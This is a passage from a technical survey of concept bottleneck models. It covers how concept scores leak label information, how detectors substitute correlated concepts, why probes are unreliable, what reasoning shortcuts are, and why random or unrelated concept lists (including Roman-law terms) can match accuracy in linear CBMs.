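As in the four-value example, information in the scores affects the answer only if the label predictor is flexible enough to use it. Lockhart and colleagues used a method that gives each point the majority label among its three nearest neighbours, both for the four clusters and for their other datasets. They chose it so that a failure to find the information would not just be the result of a badly trained network.

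The form of the scores also affects how easily the label predictor can use the information they carry. When Mahinpei and colleagues added a sigmoid to the encoder in the experiment with two features and three concepts, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 89.5%. A sigmoid is reversible, so in principle it loses no information, but it bent the boundary between the two labels into a shape that was harder for the label predictor to learn.

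A test for leakage can also miss information if it reduces a concept's representation to a single number. Concept whitening rotates a network's internal dimensions to line up with concepts and removes the correlations between them. Mahinpei and colleagues trained such a model on the digits 1 to 6, and it passed the usual checks, which summarise each dimension as a single number. But each dimension was a grid of numbers, and a small network given the whole grid could predict any of three concepts from any one dimension with over 95% accuracy.

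This might suggest that a simple label predictor is the safer choice. With a frozen encoder it does limit how much leaked information reaches the answer, but under joint training it can have the opposite effect. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. No linear predictor can compute this from the true values. An encoder trained jointly with one can get around the problem by adjusting its scores:

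| Concepts present | Score for A | Score for B | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A only | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.4 | 1 |
| B only | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |

A cut-off at 1.3 now gets every label right, and every score still rounds to the correct value. But the score for A also reveals whether B is present. These numbers are invented, but *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports the same effect in trained models. There, leakage was higher in seven of nine model classes when a linear predictor was too simple for the task.

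### Later tests on birds

Most of the early evidence came from toy data and digits. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effects in CUB, the field's standard dataset. As a reference, they trained predictors on the concept labels that annotators gave each photograph. The best predictor identified the species 37.5% of the time. Because the labels are noisy, the researchers treat this figure as a rough guide to the accuracy the concepts can support, not as a ceiling.

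They then trained an encoder on concepts alone, froze it, and fitted a linear predictor to its scores. The predictor identified the species 72% of the time. This fits Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that scores can carry much more information than the true concepts even without joint training, but the evidence is less clear than it was for the digits because the encoder learned from the cleaned-up CUB labels. These are the same for every bird of a species, so an encoder could predict every concept label correctly by recognising the species and outputting its labels. The cleaned-up labels match what annotators recorded for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, yet this encoder matched the cleaned-up labels 95.8% of the time. It must have been predicting some features that were typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

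This also limits how much extra information rounding can remove. With hard scores, the linear predictor still identified 73% of the birds, because the pattern of yes and no answers was enough to indicate the species. For a joint CBM trained on the labels of individual photographs, rounding did remove some information, and accuracy fell from 57% to 52%.

The audit by Saralajew and colleagues supports Margeloiu and colleagues on joint training. It used an encoder that scores each concept from a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, and compared joint training with training on concepts alone. With joint training, species could be predicted from the scores with 55% accuracy instead of 43%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. In Koh and colleagues' original experiments on CUB, joint training slightly raised concept accuracy, so the damage does not always show up in that measure.

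*Measuring What Matters* provides a smaller piece of evidence. It reports a concept-task leakage score of 0.05 and an interconcept score of 0.01 for an ordinary CBM, but these scores come from a single training run on automatically discovered concepts.

How much of the image the encoder could see mattered more in the audit than joint training did. With concept-only training, going from the whole image to patches of 33 pixels cut the recoverable species accuracy from 72% to 43%, and patches of 9 pixels cut it to 16%. Saralajew and colleagues caution that the networks also differed in other ways, and the smallest patches made the concept scores much less accurate. Still, most of the species information in the original scores appears to have come from outside any small patch where a concept such as wing colour would be visible.

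## When a concept detector learns a correlated concept instead

An encoder that can see the whole bird can base its "black tail" score on the wing, which works well as long as wings and tails usually match. Suppose a collection of 1,000 photographs contains these birds:

| | Black tail | No black tail |
|---|---|---|
| Black wing | 450 | 50 |
| No black wing | 50 | 450 |

Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 birds, the wing and tail are either both black or both not black. A "black tail" detector that uses only the wing is right about those 900 and wrong about the other 100, so its accuracy is 90%. Someone who saw only the accuracy would probably conclude that the detector recognises black tails and makes occasional mistakes.

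Training can easily produce a detector that relies on the wing instead of the tail if wings are larger or easier to see. A detector that outputs 0.5 for every bird has an average concept loss of 0.69. Outputting 0.9 for birds with a black wing and 0.1 for the rest cuts the loss to 0.33 without using the tail. Wing color is misleading only for the 100 mismatched birds, and a random sample of 20 photographs would include about two of them.

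### Guessing a hidden tail

It is reasonable for a detector to use the wing when a branch hides the tail, because a bird with a black wing still has a 90% chance of having a black tail. Suppose branches hide the tails of 200 of the 1,000 birds, and these 200 have wing and tail colors in the same proportions as in the table. A detector that uses the tail when it is visible and the wing otherwise gets all 800 visible tails and 180 of the 200 hidden ones right, for an accuracy of 98%.

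The two detectors differ much more when they are used somewhere else, where wings and tails match less often:

| Evidence used | 90% of birds match | 50% match | 10% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing only | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Tail if visible, otherwise wing | 98% | 90% | 82% |

The second detector also loses accuracy, but only when the tail is hidden, and its scores of 0.9 or 0.1 in those cases already reflected some uncertainty. The wing-only detector fails even when the tail is visible.

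Both detectors have interconcept leakage under the concept-by-concept inequality, because their scores carry more information about the wing than the true tail value does. The true tail value carries 0.53 bits about the wing, the wing-only score carries 1 bit, and the score that falls back on the wing carries 0.62 bits. A small amount of interconcept leakage can therefore come from a detector sensibly guessing the tail from the wing.

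In *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik show the benefits of guessing one concept from another. When they strengthened the correlation between the number and colour concepts in a digit dataset, concept accuracy and task accuracy both rose. Interventions also became more effective, which makes sense if a model can use a digit's colour to predict its number.

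*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities* argues that guessing a concept from other features is a drawback even when the guess is accurate. A person who reads "black tail" in an explanation will assume the model found a black tail in the picture. The usual CUB labels encourage such guesses because they are the same for every bird of a species.

### Images with only one of the two concepts

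The most direct test is to look at the mismatched birds separately. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) does this for pairs of concepts in CUB, comparing a model's accuracy on photographs with both concepts or neither to its accuracy on photographs with exactly one. The wing-only detector would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

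They grouped the pairs by correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0.8 for the wings and tails above. The more strongly two concepts were correlated, the worse the model did on photographs with only one of them. The pattern reversed for strong negative correlations. The correlation was at least 0.6 in 119 pairs, often because the concepts describe neighbouring parts, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown.

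Heidemann and colleagues erased the bird's bill from one photograph, but the model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. Its confidence in two of these predictions remained high when the researchers erased the whole head.

The comparison needs enough images of every kind, which real datasets often lack. The researchers could compare only 18 of 903 concept pairs in a collection of German traffic signs. One pair was "number 1" and "number 2", which had a correlation of 0.64. The accuracy gap suggested that the detector for 2 was the faulty one, but erasing the 1 from a sign barely changed either score, while erasing the 2 changed both. The researchers suspect that the model also used other features, which comparing two concepts at a time can't reveal.

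In one experiment, researchers controlled the correlation by rendering scenes of two to four solid shapes and varying how often a torus (a ring) appeared together with an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). They then tested the models on scenes in which the shapes occurred independently. Accuracy on the torus stayed high throughout, but accuracy on the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at a lower correlation with less training data. For one of the models with this drop, trained on half the data at a correlation of 0.89, accuracy on an ordinary test set with the same correlation did not reveal the problem.

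When two shapes always appeared together in training, the results depended on the pair:

| Pair in training | Accuracy on first shape | Accuracy on second shape |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Torus and cube | 100.0% | 44.0% |
| Torus and cone | 77.5% | 67.2% |
| Sphere and cube | 78.4% | 66.1% |

In the first two rows, the model learned the torus, which has a distinctive shape, and used it for both concepts. In the last two, it learned each concept only partly. When the model failed to learn cubes in the torus and cube dataset, its accuracy also fell to 77.2% on cylinders, a shape outside the pair, perhaps because cubes and cylinders share visual features that it never learned. Training a separate network for each concept raised accuracy on cylinders by 21 points but did not improve accuracy on cubes.

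A better remedy for the correlated pair is to give more weight in training to images with only one of the two concepts. In the bird example, counting each of the 100 mismatched birds nine times would bring every cell of the table to 450, so the wing would no longer help to predict the tail. With weights of 12 to 18, Heidemann and colleagues raised accuracy on the icosphere from 93.4% to 97.0% at a correlation of 0.88, and from 71.9% to 80.6% at 0.94. Accuracy on cubes correlated with cones improved by similar amounts. The method cannot be used at a correlation of 1, because there are no mismatched images to weight.

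### Changing other parts of the picture

Raman and colleagues looked for the same fault by altering parts of an image that should not matter. They define a concept's local region as a smallest set of pixels that fully determines it, such as the pixels showing the tail. A detector respects locality if changes outside that region do not change its score.

Their harshest test searches for the change outside the region that moves the score most. They ran it on artificial images with a triangle or a square at each of several positions, where each shape was independent of the others. Networks with three to seven layers all classified the shapes perfectly, yet changes outside the region could move their scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 for seven-layer networks.

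A detector can therefore respond to irrelevant pixels even when the data contains no correlation it could have learned. But the search may produce images unlike any the model would be given in use. When the researchers simply blacked out a different shape, the seven-layer model's scores changed by 0.05, compared with 0.50 when they blacked out the shape being scored.

They also blacked out parts of images in CUB and in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes whose concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. The figures are average changes in a concept's score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

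| Dataset and model | Own region hidden | Unrelated region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, ordinary CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB, concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO, ordinary CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |

On CUB, hiding the part that a concept describes had little more effect than hiding another part. When the tail was blacked out in one photograph, the model still predicted the tail colour, and Raman and colleagues think it used the head or body.

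That photograph alone doesn't show that the model ignores visible tails, because a detector that uses the wing only when the tail is hidden would give the same result. The second column is stronger evidence. Such a detector would hardly react to a hidden wing while the tail was visible, but the CUB scores changed about as much when an unrelated part was hidden as when the relevant part was.

Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models as one way to reduce the problem, partly because these models did better on the search for harmful changes. The masking results give this recommendation little support, because the models' scores barely changed whichever region was hidden. The models may be stable without depending on the right part of the picture.

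The researchers had more success with varied training data. They measured this with a third test, which compares real images with the same true value for a concept and records the largest difference in the concept's score. Increasing the share of available concept combinations in the training data from a quarter to half reduced this difference to 0.06 on the artificial images and 0.14 on CUB and COCO. However, adding combinations also added images, so some of the improvement may come from having more data. For CBMs based on CLIP, *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak et al., 2026) proposes a method that locates the pixels belonging to each concept.

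### Why a long concept list makes substitution easier

A theorem by Raman and colleagues shows how a detector could do well using other concepts alone. Suppose the model knows some concepts perfectly, and they provide *s* rules for guessing the tail, such as "if the wing is black, the tail is black". Each rule applies to at least a fraction β of the birds and is wrong at most a fraction α of the time when it applies. A detector that goes through the rules in order and uses the first one that applies has an error of at most

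α + (1 − β)^s.

With five rules that each apply to half of the birds and are wrong 5% of the time, the detector's error is at most 0.05 + 0.5⁵, or about 8%, even though it never uses the tail. The first term covers cases where a rule is wrong, and the second covers birds to which no rule applies.

The proof assumes that the rules apply independently and multiplies their probabilities. If the five rules always applied to the same birds, half the collection would still have no rule, so five near-copies of one concept would not give this guarantee. But 112 bird attributes offer many possible rules, and the true tail colour may add little to them.

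### Probes that never saw the concept

Some CBMs build their concept detectors from probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of an existing network, and a linear probe learns a single direction in those activations for each concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how much of a probe's accuracy could come from correlated features alone.

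They first trained a probe for a concept such as "horse" on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. Next they ran it on more images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without horses. Since none of its training images contained a horse, the second probe could learn only what the false positives had in common.

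Across 148 kinds of object, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the false-positive probes 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe also learned similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). By comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects often found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

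Some of the overlap may be harmless, since a cow mistaken for a horse does have legs and a similar outline, though no mane. The researchers' other tests give clearer evidence that the probes rely on the surroundings. When they replaced the background of each test image with a random one, the ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%. Images that strongly activated the "car" probe tended to show roads and buildings as well as cars, and the "building" probe often responded to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky tends to appear there.

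Training the probes on outlines of the objects helped a little. Their accuracy was 59.0% on random backgrounds, but only 63.3% on the original images. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural and may disrupt the network, so the fall in accuracy may not be due entirely to reliance on background.

### Using a correlated feature that isn't needed

In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a linear probe may use the wing even if the tail alone gives perfect accuracy. Their result concerns probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Under mild conditions, ordinary logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin solution on perfectly separable data if trained for long enough.

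A small invented example shows why. Each bird has one number for its tail and one for its wing, with positive numbers meaning black:

| Bird | Tail | Wing | Margin using tail only | Margin using both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faintly black tail, black wing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Clearly black tail, pale wing | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Faintly pale tail, pale wing | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Clearly pale tail, black wing | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

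The sign of the tail value classifies every bird correctly, but two birds lie only 1 unit from that boundary. Weighting the wing and tail equally puts those two birds 1.41 units from the new boundary, while birds that were farther away move closer. The probe with the largest possible margin therefore relies on the wing as much as the tail. A new bird with a faintly black tail (1) and a very pale wing (−2) would get a total of −1, and the probe would wrongly call its tail pale.

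Wing and tail match in only half of these birds, so knowing the wing colour gives no information about the tail colour. The match that matters is in the birds nearest the boundary, so reweighting the data to remove the overall correlation may not be enough to stop a detector from using the wing colour. Kumar and colleagues assume a frozen network whose activations already keep the two features separate, which should have made the probe's task easier.

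### How much correlation methods tolerate

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for a limit in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated 382,459 sentences with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then varied how often particular values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. For their main measure, they found the feature that correlated best with each concept and averaged those correlations.

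They compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders learn, without concept labels, to represent a network's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The probes' scores held steady until the correlation between the two concepts in the training data reached about 0.5, then declined, but the probes still beat every autoencoder up to a correlation of about 0.9. One type of autoencoder, trained on the differences between pairs of activations, had a generally lower score that stayed steady up to a correlation of 1.

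Heidemann and colleagues saw accuracy fall only at about 0.9 for the icosphere with their full training set. The two thresholds come from different models and measures, so neither works as a general safety limit. The threshold also depends on how easily a model can detect each concept and how many mismatched examples it is trained on.

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) tries to separate correlated concepts after training by making their directions closer to perpendicular, and tests this on images of celebrities and artificial birds. However, perpendicular directions can still have the wrong meanings. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway.

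### When the task fits several meanings

Some models learn concepts with few or no concept labels, using the task label and a known rule that connects the concepts to it. A concept can then acquire the wrong meaning even without a correlation. Marconato, Teso and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023). In their example, a driving model must stop for pedestrians and red lights. It can confuse the two and still stop at the right times, but the confusion becomes dangerous if someone reuses the concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights.

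We can count the shortcuts in the bird example. Suppose the task is to say whether wing and tail match, meaning that both are black or neither is. The encoder has two yes/no outputs named "black wing" and "black tail", and a fixed rule says "match" when the outputs are equal. For a bird with a black wing and tail, two "yes" outputs give the right label, and so do two "no" outputs. Each of the four kinds of bird has two pairs of outputs that give the right label, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to assign outputs to birds with 100% label accuracy.

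Only one is the intended assignment. Another swaps wing and tail, and another reverses both answers. In a fourth, "black wing" means that the parts match and "black tail" is always "yes". More photographs with the same task label would not rule out any of the 16, but other kinds of training signal or a restriction on the encoder can:

| Training signal | Encoder sees the whole bird | Each output sees only its own part |
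|---|---|---|
| "Match" label only | 16 | 2 |
| "Match" label and a second label, "both black" | 4 | 1 |
| "Match" label and concept labels for one all-black bird | 8 | 1 |
| "Match" label and wing labels for all four kinds of bird | 1 | 1 |

When each output is computed from the whole bird, the outputs are certain to have their intended meanings only in the last row. Once the wing output is correct for a bird, the match label determines the tail output, so tail labels are unnecessary. If each output is computed from only its own part, the outputs can't swap, and the only remaining shortcut is to reverse both. A single labelled bird or a second task is then enough to rule it out.

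These counts assume that the rule is known and that the encoder treats all birds of one kind alike. An ordinary CBM also has to learn its label predictor, which allows more shortcuts. If the predictor can learn any rule, it can compensate for a reversed "black wing" output by predicting "match" when the outputs differ. The number of assignments compatible with perfect label accuracy then rises from 16 to 84. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case and derives conditions for recovering both the concepts and the rule. In its experiments, existing methods often failed to meet those conditions, even with several remedies combined.

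Concept labels help only if the labeled birds include some in which the concepts differ. If the wing and tail matched on every training bird, a detector could still use the wing as a perfect substitute for the tail, even if both parts were labeled on every bird. Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, such as restricting each detector to the right part of the image, but that a couple of examples in which the concepts differ can be enough in theory. In practice, results can fall far short of this. In the icosphere experiment, accuracy was only 71.9% before reweighting at a correlation of 0.94, where about 3% of scenes would contain only one of the two shapes if each shape appeared in half of them.

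Leakage can occur even with good concept labels. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* finds that interconcept leakage can persist in concept embedding models even when training puts a heavy weight on the concept labels.

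## Accurate predictions from meaningless concept lists

Like the label-free CBM, many recent models get their concept list from a language model and their scores from a vision-language model. In some of these models, researchers have replaced the list with random strings of letters and lost almost no accuracy.

### Scoring phrases against images

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) introduced another such model, LaBo, in *Language in a Bottle*. They had GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class and used a smaller language model to split them into short phrases. They then deleted the class names and selected phrases that differed from one another and fit one class's training images much better than the others'.

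CLIP turns each phrase and each image into a vector, and LaBo uses the dot product of the two as the concept score. Only the linear label predictor needs training. Across 11 datasets, LaBo averaged 85.7% accuracy with all the training data, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors.

The label-free CBM, by contrast, trains its encoder only to reproduce CLIP's scores. For most datasets, Oikarinen and colleagues also asked GPT-3 for things often seen around each class and for broader categories that include it.

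In both models, a concept's name affects its score only through CLIP's vector for that name. The label predictor then learns from the class labels alone, and nothing in its training depends on what the names mean.

### How two linear layers become one

Let f(x) be the d numbers, or features, that an existing network computes from image x. The encoder multiplies them by a matrix W_c, which has one row per concept. The label predictor multiplies the resulting scores by a matrix W_f, which has one row per class:

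class scores = W_f · (W_c · f(x)) = (W_f · W_c) · f(x).

The product W_f · W_c is a single matrix, so the whole model is one linear classifier on the features, even with a constant added to each score. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call this the linearity problem.

Suppose there are only two features, a and b, and an ordinary classifier scores "crow" as 4a + 2b. A CBM can compute the same score from two relevant concepts or from two terms in Roman law:

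| Concept scores | Label predictor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| black wing = a + b, hooked beak = a − b | 3 × wing + 1 × beak | 4a + 2b |
| civil = a + 2b, magistrate = a | 1 × civil + 3 × magistrate | 4a + 2b |

The two models give every image the same "crow" score. In general, if the list has at least d linearly independent concepts, meaning that none of their scores is a weighted sum of the others, the label predictor can recover all the features. It can then match any linear classifier W by setting W_f = W · W_c⁺, where the matrix W_c⁺ converts the concept scores back into features.

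Such a model doesn't need its concept names to be meaningful, but it still uses its concept layer, since setting the "civil" score by hand would change the answer. Tapli and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the model ignores that layer.

With fewer than d concepts, the label predictor can no longer match every classifier, so the choice of concepts matters. If the example uses only one concept, and a and b vary independently by the same amount, "black wing" can reproduce 90% of the variation in the "crow" score, while "civil" can reproduce 64%.

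Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove a general version for k concepts whose rows in W_c consist of random numbers. The average squared error in reproducing a linear classifier's score is at most

λ_max × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² when k is less than d,

and zero otherwise. Here λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction, and ‖w‖ is the length of the classifier's weight vector. With 512 features, 256 random concepts halve the bound, while 64 reduce it by only an eighth. The bound applies to the error in the score, and a model can still choose the right class when its scores are somewhat off.

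Real concept lists can give accurate predictions with fewer than d concepts because their directions aren't random. A ten-class problem needs at most ten directions, one for each class, and a list written class by class may come close to covering them. The table compares ordinary networks with label-free CBMs that don't have their usual limit on the number of weights.

| Dataset | Features | Concepts | Label-free CBM, all weights allowed | Ordinary network |
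|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 128 | 87.5% | 88.8% |
| CUB | 512 | 211 | 74.3% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 824 | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Places365 | 2,048 | 2,202 | 48.3% | 48.6% |
| ImageNet | 2,048 | 4,505 | 74.1% | 76.1% |

Only the last two lists are long enough to match any linear classifier, but the others also come within three points of the ordinary network. The gap on ImageNet shows that training doesn't always find the matching weights even when they may exist.

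LaBo is also a single linear classifier, but its label predictor can use only positive weights, so even a long concept list doesn't let it match every classifier.

### Random words and Roman law

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether accuracy depended on what the descriptions meant. They replaced GPT-3's bird descriptions with phrases of one to five random English words, scored them with CLIP, and trained a linear classifier on the scores to identify the species in the CUB dataset. With 512 phrases, the random words did as well as GPT-3's descriptions. Accuracy was only slightly lower with 256 phrases but much lower with 64.

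They suggest that CLIP's vectors for random words are nearly perpendicular, so 512 of them preserve almost all the information in a 512-number image vector. To test this, they used phrases that combined one to three random colours with the word "wings". These relevant but similar phrases did worse than random words in long lists but better in short ones. A long list therefore benefits from variety even when its phrases are irrelevant, while a short list needs relevant phrases.

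This led Yan and colleagues to look for shorter lists. LaBo uses 10,000 phrases for CUB by default, while their method reached 60.3% accuracy with 32. Their method first uses the species labels to learn 32 useful directions, then finds the GPT-3 phrase closest to each.

Another comparison by Yan and colleagues suggests that CLIP's scores can contain information beyond the named attribute. Using 32 of CUB's human-designed attributes, a species could be predicted correctly 9.8% of the time from annotators' confidence-weighted labels and 28.7% of the time from CLIP's scores. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the human labels. Leakage could also contribute, since CLIP compares the phrase with the whole image, and anything in the image can affect the score.

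Tapli and colleagues ran a harsher test on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using two meaningless concept lists. One contained strings of 5 to 14 random letters, such as "hboxpfschan". The other contained words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law, such as "mancipatio" and "magistrate". Linear CBMs exceeded 85% accuracy with either list, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the raw features. The random list had more strings (2,500) than the network had features (2,048), so it was long enough for the collapse described above.

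Oikarinen and colleagues had already seen signs of this insensitivity. They built concept lists from ConceptNet, a database of relations between everyday words. Because ConceptNet handles long names poorly, they split "great white shark" into "great", "white" and "shark" and collected concepts related to each word. ImageNet accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 72.0% for GPT-3's list. On CUB it was only 2.2%, because ConceptNet had no concepts for names such as "groove-billed ani".

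### Checking a list before training

Tapli and colleagues propose measuring a concept list's relevance before training a CBM on it. For each image, they standardise the concept scores, take the 100 highest, convert them into proportions that add up to 1, and calculate the entropy using natural logarithms. The maximum is 4.61, when all the proportions are equal. A lower value means that a few concepts stand out, which they expect from a relevant list. A second version averages the scores within each class first.

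The results depend heavily on which vision-language model supplies the scores. These are the averages for individual images with two such models, SAIL and CLIP:

| Dataset | SAIL, relevant list | SAIL, Roman law | CLIP, relevant list | CLIP, Roman law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 3.66 | 4.50 | 4.48 | 4.48 |
| CUB | 4.31 | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.42 |
| Places365 | 3.08 | 4.51 | 4.48 | 4.47 |

SAIL separates the lists on all three datasets, but with CLIP, the Roman law list scores slightly higher for relevance to birds than the list of bird attributes. A third model, FLAIR, also ranks the Roman law list ahead on ImageNet100 and Places365. Tapli and colleagues nevertheless describe the separation as clear across all datasets and models.

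They also used the measure to clean up a list that was one-quarter random words. Random words made up 17.9% of the concepts they removed this way, compared with 13.7% when they removed concepts at random. The comparison is hard to interpret because random removal should pick random words about 25% of the time.

### Adding a non-linear layer

To prevent the collapse, Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU between two linear layers in the concept encoder. A ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the encoder and label predictor no longer reduce to one matrix. Tapli and colleagues say this forces predictions to pass through the concepts.

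Under this training procedure, their non-linear CBM reached about 85% accuracy on ImageNet100 with the relevant list and roughly 25 points less with random strings. Its results with random strings also varied more between runs. The linear CBM did about equally well with either list.

But the non-linear model still got about 60% from meaningless strings, when guessing among 100 classes would get 1%. A ReLU doesn't by itself limit the information in the scores. For any number z,

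z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z),

so an encoder with enough hidden units can pass every feature through the ReLU layer unchanged and compute the same scores as a linear encoder. The digit experiments by Mahinpei and colleagues also used non-linear encoders, and their scores leaked.

With the relevant list, the ReLU also lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 82.3%. Tapli and colleagues raised it to 85.6% by training the label predictor to imitate a linear classifier on the raw features. This rewards the label predictor for using any information in the scores that helps it reproduce the linear classifier's outputs, including leaked information. Tapli and colleagues say that models trained this way still need to be checked for leakage.

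### Limiting the concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues instead limit how many concepts the label predictor may use. Their number of effective concepts (NEC) is

NEC = non-zero weights in the label predictor ÷ number of classes.

The first section's label predictor for crows, cormorants and gulls has six non-zero weights across three classes, so its NEC is 2. To reach a target NEC such as 5, the researchers adjust a penalty that drives weights to zero during training, then delete the smallest remaining weights.

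At an NEC of 5, each class score can combine only about five concepts. Few random directions are close to the one that predicts a given class, so the model has to add up many of them to approximate it well. A relevant concept such as "red head" may provide much of that direction by itself.

Their own model, VLG-CBM, gets its concept labels from an object detector. GPT-3 lists the features of each class, the detector looks for them in the training images, and the researchers drop any concept it never finds. The encoder then learns to predict which concepts the detector found. The table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5. The random encoder is an untrained layer of random weights.

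| Dataset and underlying network | Random encoder | Label-free CBM | LaBo | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 78.7% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 44.8% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 24.3% | 59.7% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 42.0% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | n/a | 73.2% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | n/a | 75.8% |

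On ImageNet with CLIP, the random encoder's accuracy is 18.0% at an NEC of 5 and averages 39.6% over six NEC limits from 5 to 30. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy comes close to the best possible once the limit is high enough.

The last row is an important exception, because the random encoder beats the label-free CBM by 15 points there. The ResNet-18 had already been trained to identify CUB's species, so its features probably separate the species well enough that a few random combinations are enough. The label predictor could also select from 512 random concepts, since NEC doesn't limit the length of the list.

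NEC counts weights but doesn't measure how much information each score carries. In the four-value example, a single score was enough to identify the label. If a list had one concept per species and each score were an ordinary network's score for that species, NEC would be 1 and the model would be as accurate as that network.

VLG-CBM itself has a weakness of this kind because its detector looks only for concepts that GPT-3 listed for the image's true class. If GPT-3 mentioned black wings for crows but not for cormorants, every cormorant would be labelled as lacking them, even those with black wings. An encoder that learns these labels also learns to distinguish the species. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that this causes leakage in VLG-CBM. They still use a version of NEC that applies to individual decisions,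 but take their concepts from a trained network instead of a language model.

A low NEC does make explanations more complete. Many explanations show only the five concepts that contributed most. On CUB, Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each species. This changed 0.12% of predictions for VLG-CBM, which they had trained at an NEC of 5, but 49% for the label-free CBM and 81% for LaBo, neither of which had such a limit. A five-concept explanation of either model would therefore often omit concepts that determined the prediction.

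### What a random list can prove

If a random concept list does as well as the real one, the model's accuracy is not evidence that the real concepts explain its predictions. But the real concept scores may still match their names. Oikarinen and colleagues showed crowd workers the ten images that most strongly activated each of the 4,505 concept units in their ImageNet model. The workers agreed that the name fit in 76% of ratings, compared with 65% for automatically named units in an ordinary network. However, the top ten images reveal little about the lower scores, which can also carry extra information.

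Equal accuracy from the real concept list and a list of random strings doesn't prove that the real list leaks. A model that told crows, cormorants and gulls apart using only the true wing and beak values would have no leakage, even if a long list of random strings could also identify every bird.

A large drop in accuracy with a random concept list is some evidence against leakage, but doesn't rule it out. VLG-CBM would probably do badly with random strings, because a detector would rarely find "hboxpfschan" in a photograph. The model's scores for real concepts would still carry information from the species labels, which determined the concepts the detector searched for.

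The result can also depend on the amount of training data. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors. With 16 images per class, the linear classifier did better, with 81.5% to LaBo's 79.1%. LaBo starts training with a higher weight between each class and the phrases GPT-3 wrote for it, which probably helps most when there are few images to learn from. Random strings would not give the model this useful starting point, so a list that seems no better than random strings on a full dataset may still be useful on a small one.

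## When a needed concept is missing from the list

Although a long list of random strings can carry nearly everything in an image to the label predictor, a short list of meaningful concepts often leaves out something the task depends on. If "black wing" were the only listed concept, the label predictor couldn't tell crows from cormorants, even given the concept's true value.

### Missing concepts and noisy tasks

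A concept list is incomplete if the image contains information about the label that the true concept values do not:

I(Y;X|C) > 0,

where Y is the label, X is the image and C is the true value of every listed concept. With "black wing" as the only concept, 0.67 bits of uncertainty about the species remain. The image also shows the beak, which would remove all of it, so the list is incomplete by 0.67 bits.

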